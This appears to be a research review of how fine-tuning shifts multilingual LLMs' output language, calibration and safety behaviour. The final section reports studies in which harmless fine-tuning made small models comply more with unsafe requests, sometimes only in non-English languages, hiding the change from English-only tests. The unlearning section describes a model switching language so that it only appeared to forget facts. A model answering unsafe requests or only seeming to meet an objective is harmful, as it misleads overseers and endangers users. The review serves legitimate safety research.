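| gpt-oss | 62.5% | 93.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 0.0% | 92.7% |
| NemotronH | 0.0% | 87.5% |

With matched training, Qwen followed the English instruction 44.8% of the time, up from zero. The rate for gpt-oss was 62.5%, down from 95% with the first recipe. Neither Nemotron model ever followed the instruction. The researchers can't explain why the families differ, and they advise testing each model separately.

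Qwen's partial recovery suggests that the first recipe had suppressed its ability to reason in English on request. Kirouane and Petrocheilos caution that the many English traces in the matched corpus may instead have made English reasoning more likely again, without making the model any better at following instructions. Asking for a language that was in neither corpus, such as French, would help to distinguish these explanations. If English reasoning had only become more likely, the model should still fail to reason in French when asked.

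### What reinforcement learning changed

The team then trained the released Qwen model further using GRPO without a KL penalty, sampling eight responses to each of 2,000 prompts. Before training, they fixed the rewards and wrote down which results would count as success. They also trained a control model with random rewards, because random rewards have sometimes improved Qwen models.

| Version of Qwen3.6 | Reasons in Greek on Greek questions | Answer line missing | Reasons in English when told to | Accuracy |
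|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 98.0% | 24.1% | 44.8% | 73.7 |
| Random reward | 98.1% | 22.1% | 44.1% | 74.0 |
| Reward for correctness, format and finishing | 98.2% | 2.5% | 48.8% | 77.2 |
| The same, plus language | 98.0% | 5.6% | 45.9% | 77.2 |
| The same, plus language and following the instruction | 98.3% | 2.8% | 53.9% | 77.0 |

GRPO almost eliminated the missing answer lines, but the random rewards did not. GRPO also stopped the model from putting its final answer in the reasoning section, which had happened in 3.5% of responses. Accuracy rose by about 3.5 points, but the researchers don't count this as a gain because it is smaller than the range across seeds.

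A reward for following the language instruction raised compliance by only 9.1 points, to 53.9%. The team had decided in advance to call the behaviour trainable only if compliance rose by at least 15 points and reached 60%, so the result met neither condition. The team trained each version only once.

The model kept reasoning in Greek even without a language reward, whereas Li and colleagues' Qwen3 had returned to English when reinforcement learning rewarded only correctness. Kirouane and Petrocheilos limit their finding to a LoRA adapter on a mixture-of-experts model and a fairly short run of 16,000 responses. Longer training might still return the model to English.

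Reinforcement learning had more to repair in a Cantonese project. Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CantoneseLLM v2*, first pretrained two Qwen3 base models further on text from Hong Kong. To make them follow instructions, they then added the difference between the weights of Qwen's own post-trained and base models:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{Hong Kong}} + (\theta_{\text{post-trained}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

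This needed no training, but the new models also inherited the language Qwen reasons in. In one example, the smaller model answered a Cantonese question correctly after reasoning in simplified Chinese characters.

SFT on a small amount of Cantonese reasoning then cut the larger model's traces to a tenth of their length and lowered its scores. DPO recovered part of the loss. Cheng and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, multiplying each task's reward by a score for writing Cantonese in traditional characters. The larger model now reasoned in Cantonese and scored 73.16 on a Hong Kong benchmark, compared with 74.36 before SFT. The smaller model did not fully recover.

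Short reasoning probably doesn't fully explain the damage, since Qwen's Greek traces also became much shorter without a loss of accuracy. The quality of the examples may matter more. The Greek team had commercial models that could solve problems directly in Greek, while the Cantonese team found no open-weight model that wrote colloquial Cantonese, so it relied on machine-translated reasoning.

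## Why the wrong language comes out: evidence from next-token probabilities

Gnani.AI's model mostly stopped answering Hindi questions in Hindi, and the first Greek version of Qwen stopped reasoning in English on request. Training may have erased these abilities, or they may remain but other responses have become more likely. A language model writes by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability and then choosing one. If training has erased the model's Hindi, no suitable Hindi word will be among the most probable. If Hindi remains but English has become more likely, suitable Hindi words will still be near the top, below English ones.

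Both cases can produce the same low score. Researchers can tell them apart by inspecting the next-token probabilities, or by forcing the model to output a word in the right language and seeing how it continues.

### A benchmark for language confusion

Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, introduced the Language Confusion Benchmark, which covers 15 languages. In 2,600 of its prompts, the user writes in the language the answer should be in. Another 4,500 prompts are in English and ask for an answer in a different language. A language detector checks every line of each response, and the main measure is the line-level pass rate:

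$$\text{LPR} = \frac{|R \setminus E_L|}{|R|}$$

The pass rate is the share of responses with no line in the wrong language. If 20 of 100 responses are wrongly written entirely in English and another 10 contain a single English line, the pass rate is 70%. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) measures language confusion separately for tokens, lines and whole responses, which helps distinguish a stray word from a complete switch of language.

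The pass rate doesn't show whether an answer is correct. The detector also ignores lines of four words or fewer, so the benchmark would miss many of the short English answers that lowered Gnani.AI's reading scores.

Marchisio and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. These are the average pass rates for prompts in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese:

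| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 98.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.7% | 12.1% |
| Command R | 85.9% | 99.6% |
| Command R+ | 78.4% | 99.2% |

Post-training almost completely stopped the two Llama models from writing in the right language, but it made Cohere's Command models more reliable. The base models' scores can overstate their ability, because a base model may pass by writing in the right language without answering the question. Command R's base version, for example, often translated a prompt instead of answering it.

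The researchers fine-tuned Command R's base model to test whether English data could cause such a decline. SFT on English alone lowered its average pass rate from 86.2% to 77.8%, and preference training in English lowered it to 74.3%. When 10% of the SFT data was in other languages, the rate reached 98.3%. Without any fine-tuning, the base model reached 99.0% when the prompt included five worked examples, none of them in the language being tested. The base model could evidently write in these languages already and mainly needed to recognize the task.

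Meta's next release largely fixed the problem. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B averaged 99.0% over all 15 languages, and Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in CapTrack, is also nearly perfect on this benchmark. Llama 3.1 8B therefore already answered in the right language by default before Thede and colleagues fine-tuned it on legal text. The fine-tuning could have weakened this ability, but they did not run this benchmark.

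### Where the language switches

Marchisio and colleagues use the term "confusion point" for the position where a wrong language first appears. They found nine confusion points in 15 Chinese responses from Command R. At these points the model chose among an average of 3.56 tokens, compared with 1.61 elsewhere. At one, the English word "called" was only the third most likely option but still had a 22.1% chance.

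In such cases the switch is partly due to random sampling, so it helps to lower the temperature, which favors more probable tokens. Among Command R's responses with every line in the right language, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0 raised the share without stray English words from 86.5% to 97.2%.

Sampling more cautiously helps less if the most likely token is already in the wrong language. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Confusion Gate*, had Qwen3-8B translate English sentences into languages such as Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai. They examined points where the tokens available for sampling included one in a different language from the preceding token. The wrong-language token ranked first 56.74% of the time, but a token in the right language was among the top three 99.29% of the time. Always choosing the most likely token therefore lowered the share of responses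 containing stray Chinese or Japanese characters only from 4.5% to 4.2%.

These figures are good evidence that the right language was still available, but weaker evidence that the model's ability in that language was intact. A Thai token ranked second may still be the wrong word. The model was also partway through a text in the right language, which makes another token in that language more likely. And Zhang and colleagues didn't compare Qwen3-8B with an earlier version, so the result doesn't show what post-training changed.

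Part of the cause may be the way a model scores tokens. Each token has a vector $e_i$, and its score, or logit, depends on how well that vector matches the model's current internal state $h$:

$$\text{logit}_i = \|h\| \, \|e_i\| \cos(h, e_i)$$

A longer vector can give a token a higher logit than another token that matches $h$ equally well. If a Thai token has a logit of 20 and a Chinese token that matches $h$ equally well has a vector 10% longer, the Chinese token's logit is 22, which makes it $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely. In Qwen3-8B, 10.74% of Chinese and Japanese tokens have vectors among the longest 5% in the vocabulary, compared with 4.61% of tokens in Latin script and 0.14% of tokens in other scripts, including Thai and Arabic. Zhang and colleagues caution that vector length can't explain why English appears in Chinese text, since both languages have many tokens with long vectors.

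In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) replaced the first wrong-language token in Llama 3 8B's responses with a token from a multilingually tuned version of the model. This raised the average pass rate from 36.5% to 68.9%, just over half of the way to the multilingual version's 96.8%. The effect was much larger in Russian, where the rate rose from 28.0% to 78.6%, than in Korean, where it rose from 23.0% to 45.0%.

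Nie and colleagues also examined the most likely next tokens at different layers of the model. In the early and middle layers, these were mostly English, whatever the language of the prompt. In the last few layers, tokens in the right language overtook English ones when the model answered in that language, but not when it switched to English.

Switching off 100 neurons that seemed to favour the wrong language raised the share of lines in the right language from 35.7% to 77.8%. These neurons were chosen by comparing the model with its multilingual version. The share rose much less for Korean and Japanese than for most other languages, to 40.3% and 50.0%. Switching off neurons adds no knowledge of Arabic or Hindi, so the model must already have been able to write in these languages. The text also became more fluent by an automatic measure, and accuracy on a multilingual test of inference fell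 by only 1.5 points.

### How one early choice can ruin a score

After GRPO, the share of XQuAD-Indic answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%, as Raj and colleagues found. A change this large seems to require a great deal of forgetting, but it looks smaller in log-odds, the scale on which logits work. The log-odds of a probability $p$ is $\ln(p/(1-p))$, so the shift is

$$\ln\frac{0.917}{0.083} - \ln\frac{0.087}{0.913} \approx 2.40 - (-2.35) = 4.75$$

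Suppose the first word of an answer determines its language, and training adds 4.75 to the logit of every English word but changes nothing else. The probability that the first word is English then rises from 8.7% to 91.7%. The probabilities of two Hindi words fall from 60% and 20% to about 5.5% and 1.8%, but the first is still three times as likely as the second. If Hindi answers average 40 F1 points and English answers score zero, the test score falls from 36.5 to 3.3, even though the remaining Hindi answers are as good as before.

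This example illustrates the arithmetic and doesn't measure any model's weights. Raj and colleagues counted finished answers, not first-word probabilities. GRPO may also have changed many other things.

A model can switch to English at any point in a response, so even a small chance of switching at each token adds up over a long reasoning trace. If each token has a 1% chance of starting a lasting switch, about half of all responses will have switched within 70 tokens.

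Another result from Gnani.AI supports the idea that the ability survived. The released model had an F1 of only 17.72 on IndicQA in the main comparison, but it scored 60.5 on part of IndicQA in a separate long-context evaluation, where it continued a text instead of replying in a chat. Raj and colleagues report that the version from before SFT and GRPO scored 54.3 in the same format. The two tests are not directly comparable, but a model that had lost the ability to read Indian languages could hardly have scored 60.5. A brief round of distillation also restored most of the reading score that the second version had lost during judge training.

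A prompt can change a model's output language without any training. *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* (2026) added distracting Hindi text to trivia prompts. Llama 3.1 8B wrote in the Hindi script in 58.2% of its responses, and its accuracy fell by 29 points. Its weights had not changed, so forgetting can't explain the drop. But Qwen 2.5 3B lost 12.4 points under the same conditions without switching script, so a drop in accuracy doesn't prove language confusion.

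### Blocking tokens in the wrong language

If the right word is usually among the top three, removing the wrong ones should be enough. Zhang and colleagues built a small network, the Language Confusion Gate, that reads the model's final internal state before each token. It predicts which of four groups of tokens are acceptable: Chinese and Japanese, Latin script, symbols, and everything else. The system then blocks Chinese, Japanese or Latin tokens if the gate rules them out, without changing the language model's weights.

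The gate learns from the model's own most likely tokens, after a correction for vector length, so it needs no human labels. The table shows the share of translations with stray characters and accuracy on INCLUDE (a multilingual knowledge test) before and after adding the gate.

| Model | Chinese or Japanese characters | Latin characters | INCLUDE accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.0% → 0.0% | 4.4% → 0.4% | 71.1% → 70.8% |
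| Qwen3-8B | 4.5% → 0.1% | 12.1% → 2.0% | 61.4% → 61.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.0% → 0.4% | 8.4% → 2.9% | 46.1% → 46.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.2% → 0.1% | 1.0% → 0.5% | 65.0% → 65.8% |

The gate removed most of the stray text with almost no effect on accuracy. Gemma had the least stray text, which fits its stability in CapTrack.

Some foreign words, such as product names and programming terms, belong in a text. On sentences whose reference translations could include Latin script, the gate cut the share of Qwen3-8B's translations containing Latin script from 46.3% to 25.9%, below the 38.4% in the references. In a separate check, the gate allowed 86.7% of the English words that human reviewers had considered natural.

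The gate is probably less useful for a model like Gnani.AI's. It always permits the script of the preceding word, so it can't bring a response back to Hindi once the model is writing in English. It also learns from the model's preferences, so if the model strongly prefers English, the gate may learn to allow English. Because it works by script, it can't distinguish Spanish from English.

### Retraining only the wrong choice

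Choo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *TLPO*, change the model's weights but train only at the point of error. Their method, Token-Level Policy Optimization, finds the first wrong-language token in a response and takes the 16 most likely candidates at that position. It briefly continues each one to check whether it produces the wrong language, then gives it a reward $R_i$. With $p_i$ as the candidate's probability, its advantage is

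$$A_i = \frac{p_i \,(R_i - \mu)}{Z}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average reward, weighted by probability, and $Z$ scales the advantages so that their absolute values add up to 1. For example, if a Korean answer could continue with a Ukrainian word at 50% probability or with one of two Korean words at 30% and 10%, the advantages are −0.5, +0.375 and +0.125. The more likely Korean word gets three times the advantage of the other, which helps preserve the model's original preference between them.

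Choo and colleagues applied the method to four models in Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. They ran the experiment once with English words allowed and once with any English counted as an error. The table gives averages over all models and languages. It includes results for ORPO, a preference-tuning method with no reference model.

| Method | Responses without errors, English allowed | Accuracy | Responses without errors, no English | Accuracy |
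|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 96.7% | 58.4% | 63.3% | 58.2% |
| SFT | 99.1% | 50.7% | 47.2% | 50.7% |
| DPO | 98.3% | 55.9% | 72.7% | 54.6% |
| ORPO | 97.3% | 55.1% | 69.8% | 54.6% |
| TLPO | 99.2% | 58.1% | 77.6% | 56.2% |

With English allowed, TLPO removed most of the errors and reduced accuracy by only 0.3 points, while SFT reduced it by 7.6. Training can therefore change a model's choice of language with little damage to its other abilities. However, this version of the test does not count switches to English as errors, and English is the language that most of the models in earlier experiments switched to.

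Under the stricter rule, every method lowered accuracy. With TLPO, accuracy fell by about 2 points, and the score for following instructions in the target language fell more, from 50.4% to 46.2%. Choo and colleagues suggest that suppressing English distorts a model's knowledge, because English is a main language for that knowledge and for reasoning. The stricter rule also penalizes ordinary abbreviations and technical terms, so part of these losses may come from forbidding useful words.

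Training that made a few wrong-language tokens less likely also made others less likely, though the method had not trained on those directly. This fits the assumption in the log-odds example that the probabilities of a language's words can rise or fall together.

### Unlearning English and answering in Chinese

Sometimes a language other than English takes over. In *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied machine unlearning, which trains a model to stop reproducing particular facts, such as personal details. They invented 40 people and wrote seven questions about each in English, German, Chinese, Russian and Korean. Llama 2 7B and Qwen2 7B learned the answers almost perfectly. The researchers then trained both models to make some of the English answers less likely.

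Qwen2 began answering all the English, German and Russian questions, and nearly all the Korean ones, in Chinese. Llama 2 almost always kept answering in the language of the question.

When the researchers compared Qwen2's answers with English reference answers, it scored zero even on facts it was supposed to retain. When they used ChatGPT to judge the meaning instead, 90% of its answers about those facts were correct. So were 43% of its answers about the facts it was supposed to forget, the same share as for Llama 2. Qwen2 had therefore scored zero because of the language it answered in, and the unlearning had been much less successful than it seemed.

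Hwang and colleagues propose that Qwen2 switched to Chinese because doing so was an easy way to satisfy the training objective. Lowering the probability of an English answer leaves more probability for other tokens, and the Chinese words for the same fact were already likely. Two further results support this explanation. A model that had memorized the facts only in English didn't switch languages, and unlearning the facts in all five languages also prevented switching.

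The fallback language seems to vary between models. In a second experiment, Llama 3.1 8B answered English questions in Spanish. In both models, the fallback was the language whose internal representations were closest to those of English. But the second experiment used German, Hindi, Spanish and Thai alongside English, so Llama 3.1 had not memorized any of the facts in Chinese, which may partly explain why it fell back on Spanish instead. Llama 2, trained on the same languages, again almost always answered in the language of the question. Unlearning also trains a model not to give certain answers, whereas ordinary SFT trains it to give them, so we can't predict from these results which language a legal or medical model would fall back on.

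### Where the ability itself is weaker

Restoring the right language doesn't always restore the score. Raj and colleagues report that Gnani.AI also trained its released model against the judge that preferred helpful answers. After 50 steps, 43.7% of the model's XQuAD-Indic answers were mostly in Indic script, but its F1 was only 15.10, slightly lower than before. F1 penalizes extra words, and the model's typical answer was 153 characters long, compared with 18 for the second version of the model.

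Some models are also worse in certain languages. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (Philippy, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models on seven tasks and found substantially lower scores in Swahili, Telugu and Bengali than in English. Most of the tasks require only a label or a choice between given answers, so language confusion can't explain much of the gap. The paper also found no consistent link between task scores and results on the Language Confusion Benchmark. It didn't compare the models before and after post-training, so the weakness may date from pretraining.

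The Greek experiment did make that comparison, and gpt-oss-20b lost about ten points on the Greek version of MMLU. Blocking English tokens could not have recovered those points, because the model generates no text in that test.

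## Confidence and refusals in other languages after harmless fine-tuning

A model can keep its accuracy in a language and still become less safe to rely on. It may become more confident in its wrong answers, or start helping with unsafe requests it used to refuse. Accuracy scores don't measure either change. Two studies from 2026 found both changes after fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless text.

### Measuring overconfidence

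On a multiple-choice test, a model gives each option a probability, and its confidence is the probability of the option it picks. The model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Calibration matters when software accepts a model's confident answers and sends the doubtful ones to a person.

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, then compares accuracy with average confidence in each bin $B_m$:

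$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \, \big| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \big|$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with an average confidence of 90%, and 45 of them (75%) are right. It gives the other 40 with an average confidence of 50%, and 16 (40%) are right. The ECE is $0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.10 = 0.13$, or 13 points. The accuracy is 61%, and perfect calibration would not change it. An underconfident model also gets a high ECE, because the formula uses the absolute value of each gap between confidence and accuracy.

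### Surer in Yoruba but hardly more accurate

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, fine-tuned the base versions of Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on three instruction datasets in high-resource languages. They tested the models on two multilingual versions of MMLU, GlobalMMLU (42 languages, four options per question) and MMLU-ProX (29 languages, up to ten options). Each benchmark has the same questions in every language. The models only had to assign probabilities to the given answers, so language confusion couldn't affect the results.

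These are the averages over the languages of GlobalMMLU, with accuracy in percent and ECE in points:

| Model | Training data | Accuracy, before → after | ECE, before → after | ECE after training with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Alpaca | 32.6 → 37.0 | 5.1 → 24.2 | 17.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | OpenHermes | 32.6 → 37.2 | 5.1 → 31.7 | 4.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Tulu 3 | 32.6 → 35.9 | 5.1 → 18.5 | 4.3 |
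| Mistral 7B | Alpaca | 35.4 → 34.8 | 4.1 → 19.2 | 15.9 |
| Mistral 7B | OpenHermes | 35.4 → 37.2 | 4.1 → 5.3 | 4.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Tulu 3 | 35.4 → 39.1 | 4.1 → 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Alpaca | 43.1 → 44.0 | 2.3 → 16.2 | 13.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | OpenHermes | 43.1 → 43.9 | 2.3 → 7.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Tulu 3 | 43.1 → 44.0 | 2.3 → 7.3 | 3.8 |

Calibration got worse in all nine cases, while accuracy changed by less than 5 points. Training on Alpaca damaged Mistral and Llama far more than training on the other two datasets did.

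Yoruba, a West African language, was not in the training data. After training on OpenHermes, Gemma's accuracy in Yoruba rose from 27.6% to 29.6%, where guessing would get 25%, but its ECE rose from 6.8 to 24.0 points. If the model was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 54%, or 24 points above its accuracy. Llama's ECE in Yoruba rose only from 5.2 to 5.4 points after the same training.

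Low-resource languages did not have the largest increases in expected calibration error (ECE). Gemma's ECE rose from 3.2 to 31.1 in English and from 5.5 to 41.7 in Hindi, but only from 7.1 to 18.7 in Amharic. In English, accuracy also rose, from 46.1% to 52.9%.

One exception is Mistral's average ECE on MMLU-ProX, which fell from 15.0 to about 13 after training on OpenHermes or Tulu 3. But the starting average of 15.0 is hard to reconcile with the paper's results for single languages, such as 2.2 in English and 9.7 in Bengali, so the GlobalMMLU results are more reliable.

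### How label smoothing helps

The SFT loss keeps falling as the probability of each target token approaches 100%, so training can push a model's confidence higher than its knowledge justifies. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) suggests that fine-tuning can also worsen calibration by making a model's internal representations less varied. This explanation is tentative because the theoretical result linking less variety to worse calibration on unfamiliar data relies on strong statistical assumptions.

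Label smoothing changes the target. It takes a small share $\beta$ of the probability and spreads it evenly over all $K$ possible tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LS}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[ (1-\beta)\,\delta_k + \frac{\beta}{K} \right] \log p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the model's probability for token $k$, and $\delta_k$ is 1 for the token in the training response and 0 for all others. If there were only four possible tokens and $\beta = 0.1$, the target would be 92.5% for the training token and 2.5% for each of the others. The loss is lowest when the training token's logit is $\ln(0.925/0.025) \approx 3.6$ above the rest. Widening the gap further raises this loss, whereas it would still lower the ordinary loss.

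With $\beta = 0.1$, Gemma's ECE in Yoruba after training on OpenHermes was 6.5 instead of 24.0, and its accuracy was 29.0% instead of 29.6%. The method needed no Yoruba text. It probably works across languages because they share most of the network, so limiting extreme logits in one language also limits them in others.

Smoothing removed most of the calibration error added by training on OpenHermes and Tulu 3, but less than half of that added by training on Alpaca. It sometimes increased the error. Mistral's ECE in Amharic after training on Alpaca was 14.4 without smoothing, 20.4 with $\beta = 0.1$ and 32.1 with $\beta = 0.2$.

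The 2025 paper also found that smoothing helped an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model much more than the 3- and 1-billion-parameter versions. Its explanation is that small models with large vocabularies are less able to become overconfident. Yet Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model in the multilingual experiment, became the most overconfident and benefited most from smoothing, so size alone is a poor predictor of either.

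### When a threshold from English fails in Tamil

*On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models* (Ahuja, Sitaram and colleagues, 2022) found that an earlier generation of models was poorly calibrated in low-resource languages. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 decision models, which are language models fine-tuned to return a probability for each option. Software uses these probabilities for tasks such as choosing a tool or blocking a harmful message.

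On matched questions in 14 languages, accuracy averaged 3.5 points lower outside English, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower. If a developer accepts only answers above a confidence threshold that gives 95% accuracy in English, the same threshold gives 90.0% accuracy in Tamil, which is twice the error rate.

Temperature scaling, which divides a model's logits by a constant after training, is a partial remedy. Fitting a separate constant for each language, with 500 labelled examples, lowered the ECE from 4.1 to 2.9 points without changing any answers. The constant fitted to English made the models underconfident in other languages.

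These figures compare languages, so they don't show that fine-tuning caused the gap. Du and colleagues found that fine-tuning improved calibration more readily than accuracy in their own training runs. They trained models to choose between options, the same task as in the test, whereas models mostly learn to write replies from instruction data. That difference may explain why calibration improved in their runs but worsened with instruction data.

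### Harmless examples and unsafe requests

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with violence or other crimes. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) examines whether harmless fine-tuning weakens these refusals, and whether the effect depends on the language of the training data.

The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate 1,000 English prompts with responses, checked that none touched on safety, and had the model translate them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They used LoRA to fine-tune six instruction-tuned models on each language separately: Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion, and Qwen3 with 0.6 and 4 billion. The main results come from one epoch of training, averaged over three seeds. The study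 covers 357 models, including the starting models and those from longer runs and other settings.

The researchers tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests on 44 topics. Native speakers checked the translated requests and rewrote them where needed. Each model answered in English and in the language of its training data. The researchers translated the non-English answers back into English, and a grading model judged whether each answer complied with the request.

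The table shows the share of unsafe requests that the three smallest models complied with. Portuguese and Hindi were among the worst of the nine languages for Gemma 3 1B, so its figures are not typical.

| Model | Training language | English requests, before → after | Requests in the training language, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | English | 30.2% → 65.5% | – |
| Gemma 3 1B | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
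| Gemma 3 1B | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 34.5% → 38.4% | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | English | 83.2% → 69.8% | – |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% → 72.5% | 65.7% → 43.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

After training in any language except Irish, Gemma 3 1B complied much more often with requests both in English and in the training language. Both Llama models complied with more English requests whatever the training language. The 3-billion-parameter Llama complied with more requests in the training language only when that language was English, Hindi, Portuguese or Spanish. Qwen3 0.6B complied less often in both tests after training in any language except Chinese.

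The fourfold increase occurred in Gemma 3 4B, which complied with four times as many unsafe requests in Portuguese after training on Portuguese. Its compliance in English barely changed after English training and generally fell after training in other languages. A developer who tested only in English could have concluded that the model had become safer. The ratio is so large partly because models usually complied less outside English before training.

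LoRA normally multiplies its correction $BA$ by a constant, and the main runs used a fairly aggressive value of 8. With a constant of 2, Gemma 3 1B's compliance in English after Hindi training was 44.8%, well below the 76.8% in the table but still above the original 30.2%. Compliance in Hindi was about the same with either constant.

Low-resource languages were not consistently the most affected here either. In the two smallest Llama and Gemma models, compliance in the training language rose more when that language had more online text. These were the only two significant correlations among the twelve that Hawkins and colleagues calculated, and neither would remain significant after a strict correction for twelve tests. The Irish results are also harder to interpret because reviewers found 17% of the sampled training translations inaccurate, compared with at most 2% in any other language.

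### Why general scores missed the change

Hawkins and colleagues also gave the models a short version of MMLU. In Gemma 3 1B, compliance rose with scores, but in Llama 3.2 1B it rose as scores fell. In both Qwen models and Gemma 3 4B, compliance with English requests generally fell while scores held steady or rose. A developer therefore couldn't tell from an MMLU score whether a model had become more or less willing to answer unsafe requests.

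Fine-tuning on prompts that all receive helpful answers may make a model less likely to refuse without changing the knowledge that MMLU measures. The training data contained no safety examples that could have reinforced refusals.

Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, didn't reveal the problem either. It improved slightly on English text after one epoch, with no large differences between training languages. Gemma 3 1B also answered harmless prompts about as often as before fine-tuning, so it hadn't started answering more requests of every kind.

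A model can comply with fewer unsafe requests without becoming safer. Qwen3 0.6B also answered fewer harmless prompts after training, which suggests that it was becoming less able to answer at all. When the researchers extended training to five epochs, compliance with unsafe requests often fell to zero, which they attribute to the models breaking down.

To look for a cause inside the models, Hawkins and colleagues compared the average internal state $h$ for 44 unsafe prompts with the average for 44 harmless ones:

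$$v = \text{mean}(h_{\text{unsafe}}) - \text{mean}(h_{\text{harmless}})$$

They then measured how far $v$ moved during fine-tuning. English training moved it furthest in five of the six models, yet often changed compliance least. Among the Llama models, the smallest movements coincided with the largest increases in compliance with English requests. In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B, small movements coincided with more refusals. The effect on behaviour therefore can't be inferred from the size of the internal change, and these correlations don't explain why the families differ.

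### A different order of model families

In the legal fine-tuning experiment, Thede and colleagues found large multilingual accuracy losses in Llama, smaller ones in Qwen and almost none in Gemma. However, Gemma had the largest shifts from refusal to compliance. Among models trained without label smoothing, Gemma 2 also had the highest average expected calibration error (ECE) on GlobalMMLU after each of the three training sets. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest after Alpaca, and Mistral had the lowest after OpenHermes and Tulu 3.

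The experiments differ too much to rank the model families strictly. The calibration study started from base models and used an older Gemma. The refusal study used 1,000 general examples and LoRA, while Thede and colleagues used 60,000 legal and general examples for SFT. The Llama models in the main refusal experiment were also smaller and from a different release.

However, both experiments included Gemma 3 4B, so a model from the family whose multilingual accuracy held up best can still lose many of its refusals in Portuguese. Hawkins and colleagues also ran a smaller check on Llama 3.1 8B, another model from the legal experiment. Its compliance with unsafe English requests rose after training in either English or Hindi, and rose more after English training.
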